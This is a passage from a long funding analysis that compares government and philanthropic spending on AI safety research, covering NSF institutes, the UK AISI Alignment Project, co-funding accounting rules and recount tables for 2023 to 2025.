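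CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*, a short analysis from a Washington think tank, gives a lower figure of roughly $3.3 billion for non-defence AI research and development in fiscal 2025. Medical projects that use AI as a tool may explain part of the difference between the two sources, since one could count them as AI spending and the other as medicine. The lower figure is about a fifth of the $16 billion that a national commission had recommended for the year.

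Neither source gives an amount for trustworthy AI, but published papers offer a rough way to estimate one. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University group that tracks research, uses a deliberately broad definition of AI safety. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimates that 2% of AI research fits that definition. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* also uses ETO's data and reports a share of 5% for papers by American authors from 2017 to 2021. The table applies both percentages to federal grants, in millions of dollars. The yearly amounts are differences between the cumulative totals in the AI Index.

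| Year | Federal AI grants | 2% of grants | 5% of grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 430 | 9 | 22 |
| 2020 | 690 | 14 | 35 |
| 2021 | 1,670 | 33 | 84 |
| 2022 | 3,350 | 67 | 168 |
| 2023 | 4,020 | 80 | 201 |
| 2024 | 5,050 | 101 | 253 |

For comparison, 80,000 Hours put narrow-sense funding at about $40 million in 2019 and $50 million in 2020. For 2022, three philanthropic amounts add up to $110 million: Open Philanthropy's technical grants other than evaluations ($62 million), the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants ($16 million) and McAleese's estimate for FTX ($32 million). That sum leaves out policy and most fieldbuilding. American grants alone exceed this philanthropic total in 2022 at 5%, but not at 2%.

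Other countries also fund this research. In ETO's data, 40% of the safety articles had at least one American author, so if public funding elsewhere were proportional to publications, the world total would be two and a half times the American one. Governments would then have provided more than philanthropy in 2022 even at 2% ($168 million against $110 million), and at 5% they would have done so as early as 2019 ($54 million against $40 million).

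These numbers are rough because they use a share of papers to estimate a share of money. Medical grants that use AI probably produce fewer safety papers than computer science grants. Applying the 5% only to the NSF's AI grants gives $95 million for 2024. That is about twice what Open Philanthropy gave for technical safety that year, but well below the widest count of its giving, $168 million.

No direct figure is available for Europe. Stanford HAI counts about $3.7 billion of European public contracts for AI from 2013 to 2024, including $1.6 billion in Britain. It leaves out European grants, which fund much of the relevant university research, because there is no systematic data on them. Many of the contract figures are also maximums, so actual spending may be lower.

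### Four programmes up close

The case for counting public programmes depends on what they pay for. These four show the range.

| Programme | Funder | Announced | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for trustworthy AI in weather, climate and coastal oceanography | NSF | 2020 | About $20 million over five years |
| Doctoral training centres in AI | UK Research and Innovation | 2022 | £117 million |
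| Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS) | NSF and the US standards agency | 2023 | $20 million over five years |
| GARD | DARPA | Before 2023 | $10 million in one fiscal year |

The NSF set up the weather institute and four others with over $100 million, according to Digital Watch's *US National Science Foundation establishes new AI institutes*. An equal share would be about $4 million a year. Forecasters who use AI to predict hurricanes need to know when to trust it, because people can die if a forecast is wrong. The institute is therefore a good example of trustworthy AI, but it has little to do with losing control of an advanced system or with someone misusing one.

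TRAILS is closer to the subject of this comparison because it deals with AI in society generally. The University of Maryland's *UMD Leads New $20M NSF Institute for Trustworthy AI* (2023) describes a team of computer scientists, social scientists, lawyers and educators who will study what trust in AI looks like and how to earn it. According to TRAILS's *NSF Announces $140 Million Investment In Seven Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes*, each institute in that round gets up to $20 million over five years, so TRAILS also receives at most about $4 million a year.

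In August 2026 TRAILS gave five teams a total of just over $515,000. Ventsias (2026) lists three of the aims:

- make autonomous drones safer;
- measure how people express trust in AI;
- help local governments with AI policy.

None of these projects clearly meets the narrow definition. The drone project comes closest because drones act without a pilot and can hurt people, but preventing crashes is ordinary engineering safety. Advice to local governments would count only if it dealt with severe risks, and they are more likely to need help buying software. TRAILS mentions another project in the same round, on rebuilding trust after an AI system fails, which also falls outside the definition.

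These grants and the seven grants, worth just over $750,000 in total, that TRAILS (2025) announced the previous summer make up only about 16% of the institute's funding over two years. Some of the rest could support narrow-sense research, although the institute's stated mission gives little reason to think much of it does.

The British doctoral centres are the largest of the four programmes. McAleese's overview mentions them as an example of public spending on academic AI. A doctorate in these centres takes four years, so the £117 million comes to at most about £29 million a year, and less if students start in different years. Trustworthy AI is one of several priority areas, alongside health, agriculture, defence and the creative industries. If seven areas shared the money equally, trustworthy AI would get about £17 million in total. The narrow definition would include a student in that area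 who looks for dangerous goals inside a language model, but not one who studies how to make a crop-monitoring system reliable.

GARD is the hardest programme to judge. It researched defences against inputs designed to fool a machine-learning model, such as a sticker that makes a camera misread a road sign. People also use such inputs to get chatbots to explain how to make weapons, so a general defence would help to prevent catastrophic misuse, but one that works only for cameras would not. The *Genealogy* counts a full year of GARD as AI safety funding, which is generous for a narrow count but reasonable for a broad one.

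The NSF's $20 million programme on safe learning systems, which Open Philanthropy helped fund, fits the narrow definition better than any of these four.

### Why budget headings don't isolate narrow safety work

Government research plans and budgets tend to use broad headings such as "safety and security of AI systems" rather than show separately how much is spent on preventing severe risks from advanced AI. These headings include work unrelated to severe risks and leave out some work that is relevant.

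A programme's safety heading can cover a hospital's project to protect its diagnostic model from tampering, a carmaker's tests of automatic braking and a study of whether language models deceive their testers. Only the last is clearly AI safety in the narrow sense. A project on how neural networks represent information may be classified as basic research, even though it could help detect a hidden goal. Adding up the funding under the safety heading would therefore include the hospital and carmaker projects but miss the neural network project.

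Announcements create a similar problem. NSF described its seven new institutes of 2023 as promoting "ethical and trustworthy AI systems", but most of them had other themes. The previous round, in which NSF announced $220 million for 11 institutes, had even less to do with trustworthiness. Its aims included helping older adults live independently and improving farming and food supply.

NITRD's *FY25 National AI Institutes*, an official report to which several agencies contribute, counts 25 institutes and breaks their funding down by agency. This shows who paid, but finding out what the money was for would require reviewing the projects. At $4 million a year per institute, counting all 25 would give a total of $100 million a year, while counting only the weather institute and TRAILS would give $8 million.

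### What a broad definition brings in

ETO's study of research papers sorts them by content, so it shows what such a project-level count might find. ETO defines AI safety research as work to make AI systems do what they are meant to do in real-world conditions, with few harmful side effects. It had staff label a sample of papers using this definition, then trained a classifier to do the same for English-language AI research.

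The definition includes aligning AI with human values and monitoring and controlling AI systems, which are both central to the narrow sense of AI safety. It also includes explainability, bias, testing and training for users. The prominent clusters in ETO's roughly 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022 were mostly about more specific technical faults in existing systems. The examples below show how the same topic can fall within the narrow sense or outside it.

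| Topic | Would count in the narrow sense | Would count only in the broad sense |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning, or corrupting what a model learns from | A planted trigger that makes an advanced model help with an attack | A spammer who teaches an email filter to let spam through |
| Explainability | Finding a hidden goal in a language model | Telling a customer why a bank refused a loan |
| Detecting unfamiliar inputs | Noticing when a powerful agent faces conditions nobody tested | Noticing that a hospital has changed its scanner |
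| Algorithmic fairness and gender bias | Rarely any | A hiring tool that marks women down |

Fairness and gender bias are the clearest examples of topics that count only under the broad definition. For the other topics, whether a paper also fits the narrow definition depends more on the system and the possible harm than on the topic. ETO doesn't report how many papers concern severe risks, so its 2% can't be used as an estimate of the narrow share. ETO's update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, found about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, which was still around 2% of AI research because the rest of the field was also growing quickly. It warns that its numbers are estimates and that the classifier sometimes includes papers by mistake.

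ETO also excludes most research on privacy-preserving machine learning from its AI safety count, although public programmes for trustworthy AI often fund it. ETO's *Who cares about trust?* describes a separate search for trustworthy-AI research, in which privacy was one of the most common topics. The search found 29,858 articles over five years, very close to the total for AI safety, but the two sets only partly overlap. Public policy papers are also less likely to meet ETO's safety definition, which excludes some of the AI governance research that donors count in their totals.

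### An estimate that academia matches effective altruism

Papers and budgets show how large the adjacent field is but not how much it helps make advanced AI safe. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a 2020 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tries to estimate this contribution. It argues that academics in related areas contribute at least as much, to within an order of magnitude, as people who work on AI safety in and around effective altruism. McAleese mentions this estimate in his overview.

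It is a Fermi estimate, which multiplies several rough guesses to get a result of about the right size. The post starts with 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI. It then estimates the share of their work that would help people to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with broad abilities comparable to a person's:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

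C is the share of academic AI work that aims to make systems more capable, and S is the share that aims to make current systems safe. CS is the part of the capability work that also helps with current safety. SL is the part of current safety work that also helps with AGI.

The author invites readers to substitute their own values. The following example shows how the estimate behaves, using illustrative values that are not the post's own. It assumes 90,000 academics, with C at 80%, CS at 5%, SL at 10% and S at 2%, the last taken from ETO's count.

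1. The capability work that also helps with current safety is 80% × 5%, or 4% of the field's work.
2. Adding the 2% that is directly about current safety makes 6%.
3. If a tenth of this helps with AGI, the relevant share is 0.6%, or the work of 540 academics.
4. The post assumes that such work is 80% less effective than work aimed directly at AGI. That leaves the equivalent of 108 full contributors.

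For the other side of the comparison, the post cites a review of 2019 research that covered about 110 researchers, most of them in or near effective altruism. With these inputs, the two groups are almost equal even after the large discount.

Several choices in the post keep its total for academia low. The post leaves out other academic fields and companies' safety research. About a third of the work it credits to effective altruism happens at universities, but it counts that work only under effective altruism.

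Still, small changes in the guesses change the estimate a lot. If 1% of current safety work helps with AGI instead of 10%, academia's contribution falls from 108 people to 11. If 30% helps, it rises to 324. Two thirds of the 108 in the example comes from capability research with a safety benefit, so a reader who doesn't accept that such research helps would get 36.

The comparison has also changed since 2020. McAleese later estimated that 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, more than five times the example's 108 for academia. ETO's annual count of safety papers grew about fourfold between 2018 and 2023, so academia may have kept up with much of the growth in full-time workers, provided the new papers were as relevant as the old ones.

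The author, then a PhD student, was highly confident that academia made a notable contribution but had little confidence in the figures. After reading the replies, the author concluded that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound". That seems fair for the claim that academia's contribution is more than negligible, but it is too generous for the claim that the contributions are equal, which depends on the numbers.

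### McAleese's range in dollars

McAleese's range for academic spending is $220,000 to $64 million a year, and his best guess of about $1 million is much closer to the low end. A natural midpoint for a range this wide is the geometric mean, about $3.8 million, which is roughly 17 times the low end and one-seventeenth of the high end.

He justifies the low number by saying that donors already fund most academic safety groups. That is a good reason not to count those groups twice, but it doesn't apply to the academics in the Fermi estimate, who mostly don't describe their work as AI safety and have other funding. Leaving them out requires judging that their work isn't relevant enough.

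The Fermi estimate can't directly replace McAleese's number, because its 80% discount is for usefulness and doesn't lower the cost. If each of the 540 academics in the example costs $100,000 a year, their relevant work costs $54 million, close to the top of McAleese's range, while its discounted value is about $11 million. A spending tally that counts this work as AI safety should use the $54 million, because a government pays the full price of a project even if the result is only a fifth as useful.

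Only part of that would be public money. According to McAleese, the federal government funds about 40% of basic research in the United States. That share of his $64 million figure is about $26 million, and the same share of his best guess is $400,000. The choice between the two figures affects the result far more than any uncertainty about how universities are financed.

### Does the work reduce the risks that narrow tallies are about?

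People who want to count broad research argue that a method can be useful for AI safety regardless of why researchers developed it. Researchers outside effective altruism developed inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what a person wants from how they behave, and adversarial training, which improves a model by showing it inputs that make it fail. Both later became part of AI safety research. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* also points out that transparency, the ability to see what a system has learned, was central to six of the 11 proposals for aligning AGI in a review from the time.

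A comment on the post quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel on why the same problem can arise in an ordinary product. A cleaning robot that only tries to minimise dust might throw out dusty valuables or rip open a sofa to reach the dust inside. Its makers can't sell it until they find a better way to specify its goal, so they have a commercial reason to work on a small version of the alignment problem. CSIS makes a related case for public money, listing interpretability (working out how a model reaches its outputs) among the topics that companies have little incentive to fund.

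People who exclude most of this work answer that a hard problem needs researchers who are trying to solve it. One commenter on the Fermi post put about 30% weight on its comparison being roughly right and guessed that effective altruists did 70% of the work by value. That share would mean a discount of about 91% instead of 80% in the example above. Another commenter compared the post's reasoning to saying that animal welfare isn't neglected because a huge academic field studies animals.

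The sharpest disagreement is over explainability, because it is a large part of the broad field and sounds directly relevant. A commenter who worked on medical AI thought that more than 90% of explainability research had no relevance to existential safety, though this is one person's estimate from some years ago. Much of the research produces an explanation after a model has given its answer, often to increase users' trust, and the explanation may not describe how the model works. The commenter cited one study that found popular methods useless for understanding a model's mechanism, and another that found they did little to help people predict its behaviour. Someone looking for a hidden goal needs to know what the model is computing, and a plausible story about its answers could mislead them.

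People also disagree about what "AI safety" means. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, by a founding research director of AISI, argues that researchers adopted the term around 2015 partly to make concern about extinction more respectable by grouping it with problems such as self-driving cars that crash. On this account, counting work on those cars as AI safety is a mistake, because the term was made broader than the original subject. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that members of the AI safety community themselves often apply the term in ways that conflict with their stated understanding of it. This history can explain why donors and governments use the term differently, but it can't show which research will help.

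Both sides are probably right about some of the research. Work on defending models from attack or understanding their internal mechanisms can serve the narrow purpose however it is labelled, while a study of gender bias in hiring software is valuable for other reasons. Most of the public money funds work between these cases, and nobody has checked enough grants to say how much of it serves the narrow purpose.

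A tally should apply the same rule to public funders and donors. The narrow tallies count Open Philanthropy's technical grants in full, even though Berger said that some of the earlier ones had disappointing results. Discounting public research by 80% or 90% as less useful, while counting every donor's grant in full, would overstate philanthropy's share. It is fairer to count the full cost of each project whose subject is a severe risk from advanced AI and exclude the rest. Under that rule, a government grant to look for hidden goals in language models would count in full, and a donor's grant to explain loan decisions would not count.

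## Programmes paid for by governments and donors together

A public programme that fits the narrow sense of AI safety may still include private money. This is true of the US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems and of AISI's Alignment Project. A tally can treat a shared programme in any of three ways:

- Credit the body that runs it. If a public body runs the programme, all the money counts as public.
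- Credit each contributor with what it paid.
- Count it on both sides. The public body gets the whole programme, and each outside contributor also gets its own payment.

Crediting each contributor with its share of the money best shows who pays, while crediting the body that runs the programme is more useful for seeing which sector decides what to study. Counting a joint programme under both public and philanthropic funding counts some of the money twice. People can do this by accident if they add government announcements to donors' grant databases.

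### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF's call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $20 million, half in fiscal 2023 and half in fiscal 2024. Small projects could get up to $800,000 over three years and large ones up to $1.5 million over four. NSF planned to fund up to five small and four large projects in each round, which would cost $10 million if they all got the maximum.

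The call names Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as partners but gives no split of the money. The $5 million figure comes from Open Philanthropy, which recommended a grant of that size to NSF to pass on to research projects and listed it under risks from advanced AI.

The donors' $5 million is probably part of the $20 million. NSF described the $20 million as the total it would invest, and its template acknowledgement for grantees mentions funds that the two donors provided to NSF. If so, NSF paid $15 million, or 75%. If the donors' money was additional, the programme's total was $25 million and the public share was 80%.

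According to the call for proposals, NSF ran the review and made the award decisions, while the donors could "only observe the review process" and see the proposals and anonymous reviews. The donors' employees could not join a proposal even as unpaid collaborators. But some people in the field believed that Open Philanthropy's staff helped evaluate the proposals, and took this as a sign that the winning projects were relevant to advanced AI.

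The donors may have had more influence on the call, which describes the programme as building on joint goals. It invites work on inspecting the internal logic of models, and its examples of undesirable behaviour include systems that competently pursue unintended objectives. Both topics are standard in AI safety, narrowly defined.

Most of the first awards are further from those concerns. NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, about $1 million each on average, and credited only itself in the headline. One project stress-tests software for self-driving cars, and another studies power systems during rare events. A Harvard project on keeping generative AI within its intended behaviour comes closer to the narrow sense, as does a project at UCLA and the University of Illinois that aims partly to align AI with human values. People in the field have disagreed about how many of the projects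 are relevant to advanced AI, with answers ranging from one to most.

If only the Harvard and UCLA projects counted, and each received the average amount, the narrow-sense total would be about $2 million of the $10.9 million. The choice of which projects to count therefore matters much more than whether the donor is credited, which removes only a quarter of the programme from the public total.

Taxpayers paid NSF's $15 million, even if NSF would not have started the programme without a partner. In that case, the donor arguably deserves credit for drawing that money into the field as well as for its own $5 million, which would be a good reason for a donor to make such a grant.

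### Who pays for the Alignment Project

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million, and new backers brought the total to £27 million in February 2026. According to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 applications and chose 60. The average award is about £450,000.

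These projects fit the narrow sense better than most of NSF's. One grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit designing an AI system to be safe from the start, with one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. In another project, economists from Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could help people control advanced AI.

UK AISI lists 16 backers but doesn't publish what each one gave, so the table gives only the amounts that are public. CIFAR (the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research), a research charity, distributes the Canadian AI Safety Institute's contribution.

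| Backer | Sector | Published contribution |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Public | None |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute and CIFAR | Public | C$1 million (about £0.55 million) |
| ARIA | Public | None |
| UK Research and Innovation | Public | None |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | Public | None |
| OpenAI | Company | $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) |
| Amazon Web Services | Company | Up to £5 million in computing credits |
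| Anthropic | Company | None |
| Microsoft | Company | None |
| Schmidt Sciences | Philanthropy | None |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Philanthropy | None |
| Halcyon Futures | Philanthropy | None |
| Renaissance Philanthropy | Philanthropy | None |
| Safe AI Fund | Investor | None |
| Sympatico Ventures | Investor | None |

Canada's is the only government contribution with a published amount, about 2% of the £27 million. Britain presumably paid much more, but AISI, ARIA and UK Research and Innovation have not published their shares. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives a figure only for OpenAI, which leaves £6.4 million of the £12 million increase without a named source.

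A listed backer may not have contributed its own money. OpenAI says Renaissance Philanthropy is helping to administer its grant, so a separate entry for Renaissance could count OpenAI's £5.6 million twice. OpenAI also says its grant has no influence on which projects are funded.

Government of Canada (2025) announced C$1 million for the British-led project, but the money stays in Canada, where it supports four researchers at the universities of Toronto and Alberta. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that each project gets C$165,000 for one year and may get a second. The first year costs C$660,000, and extending all four projects would bring the total to C$1.32 million. The grants come from the Canadian institute's own research programme, so a tally that includes both that institute's budget and the full £27 million probably counts the grants twice.

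### Cash, computing credits and investment

The backers don't pool all their money. UK AISI's *How to apply* says each funder may score applications by its own criteria and set its own grant terms. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends four to six months for projects that AISI funds directly, but six to 24 months for the programme in general. AISI therefore runs the programme but doesn't fund every grant in it.

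Successful applicants can receive cash, computing credits or both. At the launch, the UK government announced up to £5 million in credits from Amazon Web Services without specifying whether they were part of the £15 million. UK AISI's answer to applicants' questions suggests they were separate. It described £15 million as available to distribute to projects, and UK AISI elsewhere mentioned a "substantial compute budget with AWS and other providers". If the credits were included, the programme started with only a little over £10 million in other funding. Transformer reported that Anthropic would also provide computing, but no value for it is public.

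Credits are company contributions, so they belong in neither the public nor the philanthropic total. For-profit applicants may receive investment in exchange for a share of their company, and any such investment included in the £27 million should be subtracted from a grant total.

The £27 million is also a total of awards, which researchers will receive over time. In a March 2026 answer published on Parallel Parliament, a minister described the Alignment Project as distributing "up to £27m". AISI normally pays researchers monthly in arrears, after they report on their progress. The awards were announced in February 2026 and some projects last up to two years, so some of the money may not reach researchers until 2028.

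A second round now looks unlikely before 2027. In February 2026 the UK government promised one for that summer. By August, UK AISI said in *The Alignment Project* that applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to run other academic grants. It gave no reason, but the departures from its alignment team to Resolution may have made another round harder to run. Resolution's own grants may take over part of the programme's role.

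### The public share under each rule

In the table, the donor's $5 million for the NSF programme is assumed to be part of the $20 million. Some amounts for the Alignment Project are missing, so only an upper limit on its public funding can be calculated under two of the rules. This limit is calculated by counting every pound without a published source as public money.

| Rule | NSF programme | Alignment Project | Alignment Project if Amazon's £5 million is inside the total |
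|---|---|---|---|
| Credit the body that runs it | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Credit each contributor | 75% | At most 79% | At most 61% |
| Count it on both sides | 80% | At most 83% | At most 72% |

If each contributor is credited separately, the public share of the Alignment Project's funding is probably well below 79%, since Schmidt Sciences, Microsoft and others presumably gave something. Half, or £13.5 million, is a reasonable guess, but AISI could have paid for most of the first £15 million or a fairly small part of it.

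Taking private money out of the public total doesn't always raise the philanthropic total. The $5 million in the NSF programme moves to the philanthropic total, but the only private amounts on record for the Alignment Project come from OpenAI and Amazon, so they count as corporate money.

### Which rule the published tallies follow

*A genealogy of AI safety* counts the full $20 million from NSF as government money, along with the full £27 million for the Alignment Project (about $34 million at its exchange rate), which it credits to AISI. It appears to count Open Philanthropy's $5 million as both government and philanthropic money. Its $10 million for Schmidt Sciences probably comes from a separate programme, because Schmidt Sciences had already awarded more than $10 million to 27 safety projects when it joined the Alignment Project (Schmidt Sciences, 2025).

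McAleese probably also counts part of the NSF programme as both public and philanthropic funding, because he takes the donor's total from its database, which lists the $5 million under AI risk.

Transformer credited the whole £15 million launch sum to the British government when it compared the sum with Open Philanthropy's spending. *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a short forum post, also compared the whole fund with Open Philanthropy's yearly spending and presumed that the fund was smaller, which it was by a wide margin.

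The funder bulletin covers only donors, so it in effect credits money to whoever contributed it. Adding its totals to the £27 million would count any money from Schmidt Sciences or the Tactical Opportunities Fund twice.

### How much the choice changes the totals

Crediting each contributor separately has little effect on the overall comparison. It takes $5 million of NSF's programme out of the *Genealogy*'s government total and, if half of the Alignment Project is private, another $17 million. The total then falls from $339 million to $317 million, and the government share of all itemised grants from 44% to about 42%. Even if none of the Alignment Project were public, which is certainly wrong, the share would be about 40%. Philanthropy accounts for more of the running total than government in each case.

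The same change would also leave governments ahead in money announced since 2023, with $317 million against at most $218 million for donors and companies together.

For 2023, crediting Open Philanthropy with a quarter of NSF's $10 million lowers the public total by $2.5 million. Even before that adjustment, philanthropic funding exceeded public funding by $22 million to $37 million in McAleese's figures, with the British taskforce included. For 2025, philanthropic commitments were at least $426 million, about 12 times the total funding of the Alignment Project.

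A bigger mistake would be to add the Alignment Project's £27 million to the budgets of the public bodies that back it. AISI's contribution presumably comes out of its yearly budget, and the ARIA and Canadian shares out of theirs, so this would count the British and Canadian money twice in the public total, whichever rule the tally uses for donors.

The choice of rule matters most in estimates that count only AISI's grants to outside researchers. The Alignment Project and the £5 million Challenge Fund total £32 million if all the funding is credited to AISI. If half of the Alignment Project's funding is private, the public total falls by 42% to £18.5 million.

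## The same years counted under four definitions

Recounting the funding for 2023, 2024 and 2025 under four definitions shows which choices determine whether governments or donors are counted as the larger source. Each definition adds to the one before it.

1. Outside research grants: money for narrow-sense research at universities, nonprofits and companies, excluding evaluations.
2. All research: the same grants plus the safety institutes' in-house research.
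3. Full narrow sense: all of the above plus evaluations. Institutes don't publish separate budgets for policy staff, so this definition also includes policy work and fieldbuilding for both sectors.
4. Broad sense: all of the above plus public programmes for trustworthy AI.

### Inputs and rules

This section counts public programmes at their yearly average. ARIA's £59 million programme has no stated length, so its range assumes three to five years. Single grants from NSF or a donor count in full in the year of the award, because donors' yearly totals don't show how long each grant lasts. The section converts pounds at $1.25 for 2023 and 2024 and at about $1.34 for 2025, the October 2026 rate Hürriyet Daily News used to convert AISI's extra £120 million.

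The table gives the inputs in millions of dollars. Where 2024 has two figures joined by "or", the first comes from Open Philanthropy's public grants database and the second from its published totals.

| Input | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, whole budget | 32 to 47 | 62 to 82 | 89 |
| AISI, outside grants only | 0 | 0 to 5 | 6 to 38 |
| Other safety institutes | 0 | 10 to 27 | 17 to 32 |
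| ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme | 0 | 15 to 25 | 16 to 26 |
| NSF's safe learning programme and university research | 9 to 11 | 9 to 11 | 1 |
| AI Safety Summit | 0 to 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Broad trustworthy-AI programmes | 80 to 500 | 100 to 630 | 70 to 630 |
| Open Philanthropy, research without evaluations | 25 to 43 | 11 or 21 | 72 to 157 |
| Open Philanthropy, all AI safety | 46 | 28 or 168 | 351 to 400 |
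| Other donors | 36 to 49 | 38 to 68 | 75 to 154 |

The earlier comparisons left out one of AISI's outside grant programmes, the Systemic Safety Grants. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*, AISI expected to fund about 20 projects with the first £4 million and had £8.5 million for the whole scheme. The high figure for 2025 includes the full £8.5 million, the Challenge Fund and the first £15 million of the Alignment Project, as if AISI had paid it all in that year. The low figure spreads the Challenge Fund and half of the Alignment Project over three years and leaves out the Systemic Safety Grants.

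The low figures for broad programmes are American federal money alone, multiplied by ETO's 2% share of safety papers. The high figures use the 5% share and are multiplied by two and a half to cover the rest of the world. There is no total for American grants in 2025, so that year's low figure is based on CSIS's $3.3 billion and its high figure on the 2024 grants.

The 2025 research figure is the least certain of the donor figures. Coefficient Giving reported $157 million for technical safety that year but didn't say how much went to evaluations. If evaluations took a little over half, as they did in 2024, $72 million was left for research.

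The 2024 figure for other donors starts from the $38 million left in McAleese's count after Open Philanthropy and NSF. The high end adds $30 million for Longview Philanthropy, which directed over $60 million in 2025 and described this as more than double its 2024 figure. Nobody has published how much of the other donors' money paid for research, so under the first two definitions the range runs from counting none of it to counting all of it.

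### The recount

The totals below, in millions of dollars, are calculated from these inputs and are not published estimates. For the two research definitions, the totals use the same range as the earlier AISI calculation, in which testing takes between a third and two thirds of the institutes' budgets. Each cell ends with the name of the sector that has the larger total.

| Definition | 2023 | 2024, grants database | 2024, donor's own figures | 2025 |
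|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside research grants | Public 9 to 11, donors 25 to 92. Donors | Public 24 to 41, donors 11 to 79. Unclear | Public 24 to 41, donors 21 to 89. Probably donors | Public 23 to 65, donors 72 to 311. Donors |
| All research | Public 20 to 42, donors 25 to 92. Probably donors | Public 48 to 109, donors 11 to 79. Probably governments | Public 48 to 109, donors 21 to 89. Probably governments | Public 52 to 108, donors 72 to 311. Probably donors |
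| Full narrow sense | Public 41 to 93, donors 82 to 95. Probably donors | Public 96 to 145, donors 66 to 96. Governments | Public 96 to 145, donors 206 to 236. Donors | Public 123 to 148, donors 426 to 554. Donors |
| Broad sense | Public 121 to 593, donors 82 to 95. Governments | Public 196 to 775, donors 66 to 96. Governments | Public 196 to 775, donors 206 to 236. Probably governments | Public 193 to 778, donors 426 to 554. Unclear |

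Under the full narrow definition, government funding for 2023 comes close to donor funding only if the summit cost that DSIT disclosed is added to the taskforce's budget. Without the summit cost, the public total is at most $58 million.

The donors' figure for 2023 is also probably too low. Open Philanthropy has published no total for that year, so the table uses McAleese's figure of $46 million from the grants database. For 2024, Open Philanthropy's own total was 2.6 times McAleese's. The same ratio in 2023 would put Open Philanthropy at about $120 million and all donors at $155 million or more, well above the public total even when that total includes the summit.

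### Does Open Philanthropy's own total cancel the government lead?

Under the full narrow definition, governments lead in 2024 using the grants database's figure of $28 million for the donor, but philanthropy leads by at least $61 million using the donor's own figure of $168 million.

The $168 million is the fairer match for the institutes' whole budgets, but if fieldbuilding counts for donors, comparable public spending should count too. The obvious candidate is the trustworthy-AI share of Britain's doctoral training centres, about $5 million a year. A public event on the scale of the 2023 summit would add $35 million, though no such cost is on record for 2024. Even with both included, public spending would remain below donor spending.

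With policy and fieldbuilding left out for both sectors, governments probably paid for more work than donors in 2024, although donors paid for more AI safety work overall. Open Philanthropy's technical grants that year, including evaluations, came to $46 million. Even if all the other donors' money also went to technical work, philanthropy's total would be $84 million to $114 million, compared with $96 million to $145 million for governments. The public range still includes some policy staff, so the real gap is smaller.

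The line between technical work and fieldbuilding isn't sharp. Coefficient Giving recently approved an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Recruiting them is fieldbuilding, but the work they then do is research. Epoch AI's renewal covers benchmarks, data and new work on the economics of AI. Nobody outside the organisation can divide such grants exactly, so the technical comparison is less reliable than the one that includes everything.

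The same substitution could eliminate the government lead in the 2026 dataset that first reported governments overtaking philanthropy. For money announced from 2023 to June 2026, that dataset has $339 million from governments and at most $201 million from donors and companies. Replacing its 2024 figure for Open Philanthropy, $3.8 million, with $168 million raises the upper limit for donors and companies to $365 million, slightly above the government total. Adding the $82 million of missing American and British budgets would put governments ahead again, but also adding Coefficient Giving's $351 million for 2025 would put donors and companies well ahead.

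### Spreading the donors' money too

The recount spreads public budgets over several years but takes donors' commitments in full, which favours donors in years when they sign long grants.

If Coefficient Giving's commitments last two years on average, its 2025 figure falls from $351 million to about $260 million. Adding the low figure for other donors brings the philanthropic total to $335 million, still more than twice the highest public total in the full narrow sense.

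The result for 2024 is less certain. Half of that year's $168 million plus half of the previous year's $46 million is $107 million, and adding the low figure for other donors brings the total to $145 million, which equals the top of the public range. This is the least favourable case for donors, because the $46 million is probably an undercount and the public figure is based on the largest plausible budgets. Still, philanthropy's lead in money available to spend in 2024 could have been much smaller than its lead in commitments.

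Spreading also weakens the finding for all research in 2025. Coefficient Giving's research funding, excluding evaluations, could then be as low as $47 million, which is less than the smallest public total. Donors would still lead if the other funders paid for enough research, but their published figures don't show whether they did.

### The break-even share

Broad public programmes are so large that a small change in the percentage counted can change the leader. Rather than choose a percentage, one can calculate how much of the broad spending would have to count for the two sectors to tie. This is the break-even share, *t*:

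t = (P − eI) / B

P is philanthropic money, I is the institutes' combined budget, and B is the yearly budget of the broad public programmes. The fraction of I that counts is e, which is 1 if everything is included and ½ if half is left out as testing. The share of B that must count as AI safety for public and philanthropic funding to be equal is t, so the formula comes from setting the public total, eI + tB, equal to P. If more than t of B counts, governments provide more than philanthropy.

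For 2023, the low figure for philanthropic funding is $82 million and the high figure for government institutes is $47 million, a gap of $35 million. American federal AI grants came to $4,020 million that year, so government funding would match philanthropic funding if 0.9% of those grants counted as safety funding. With the high philanthropic figure and the low institute figure, the share needed is 1.6%.

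The table repeats the calculation for later years, with amounts in millions of dollars. It uses Open Philanthropy's own total for 2024. It assumes federal grants in 2025 and 2026 stay at their 2024 level because no later total is available.

| Year | P | I | B | t if all institute money counts | t if half counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 82 to 95 | 32 to 47 | 4,020 | 0.9% to 1.6% | 1.5% to 2.0% |
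| 2024 | 206 to 236 | 72 to 109 | 5,050 | 1.9% to 3.2% | 3.0% to 4.0% |
| 2025 | 426 to 554 | 106 to 121 | 5,050 | 6.0% to 8.9% | 7.2% to 9.9% |
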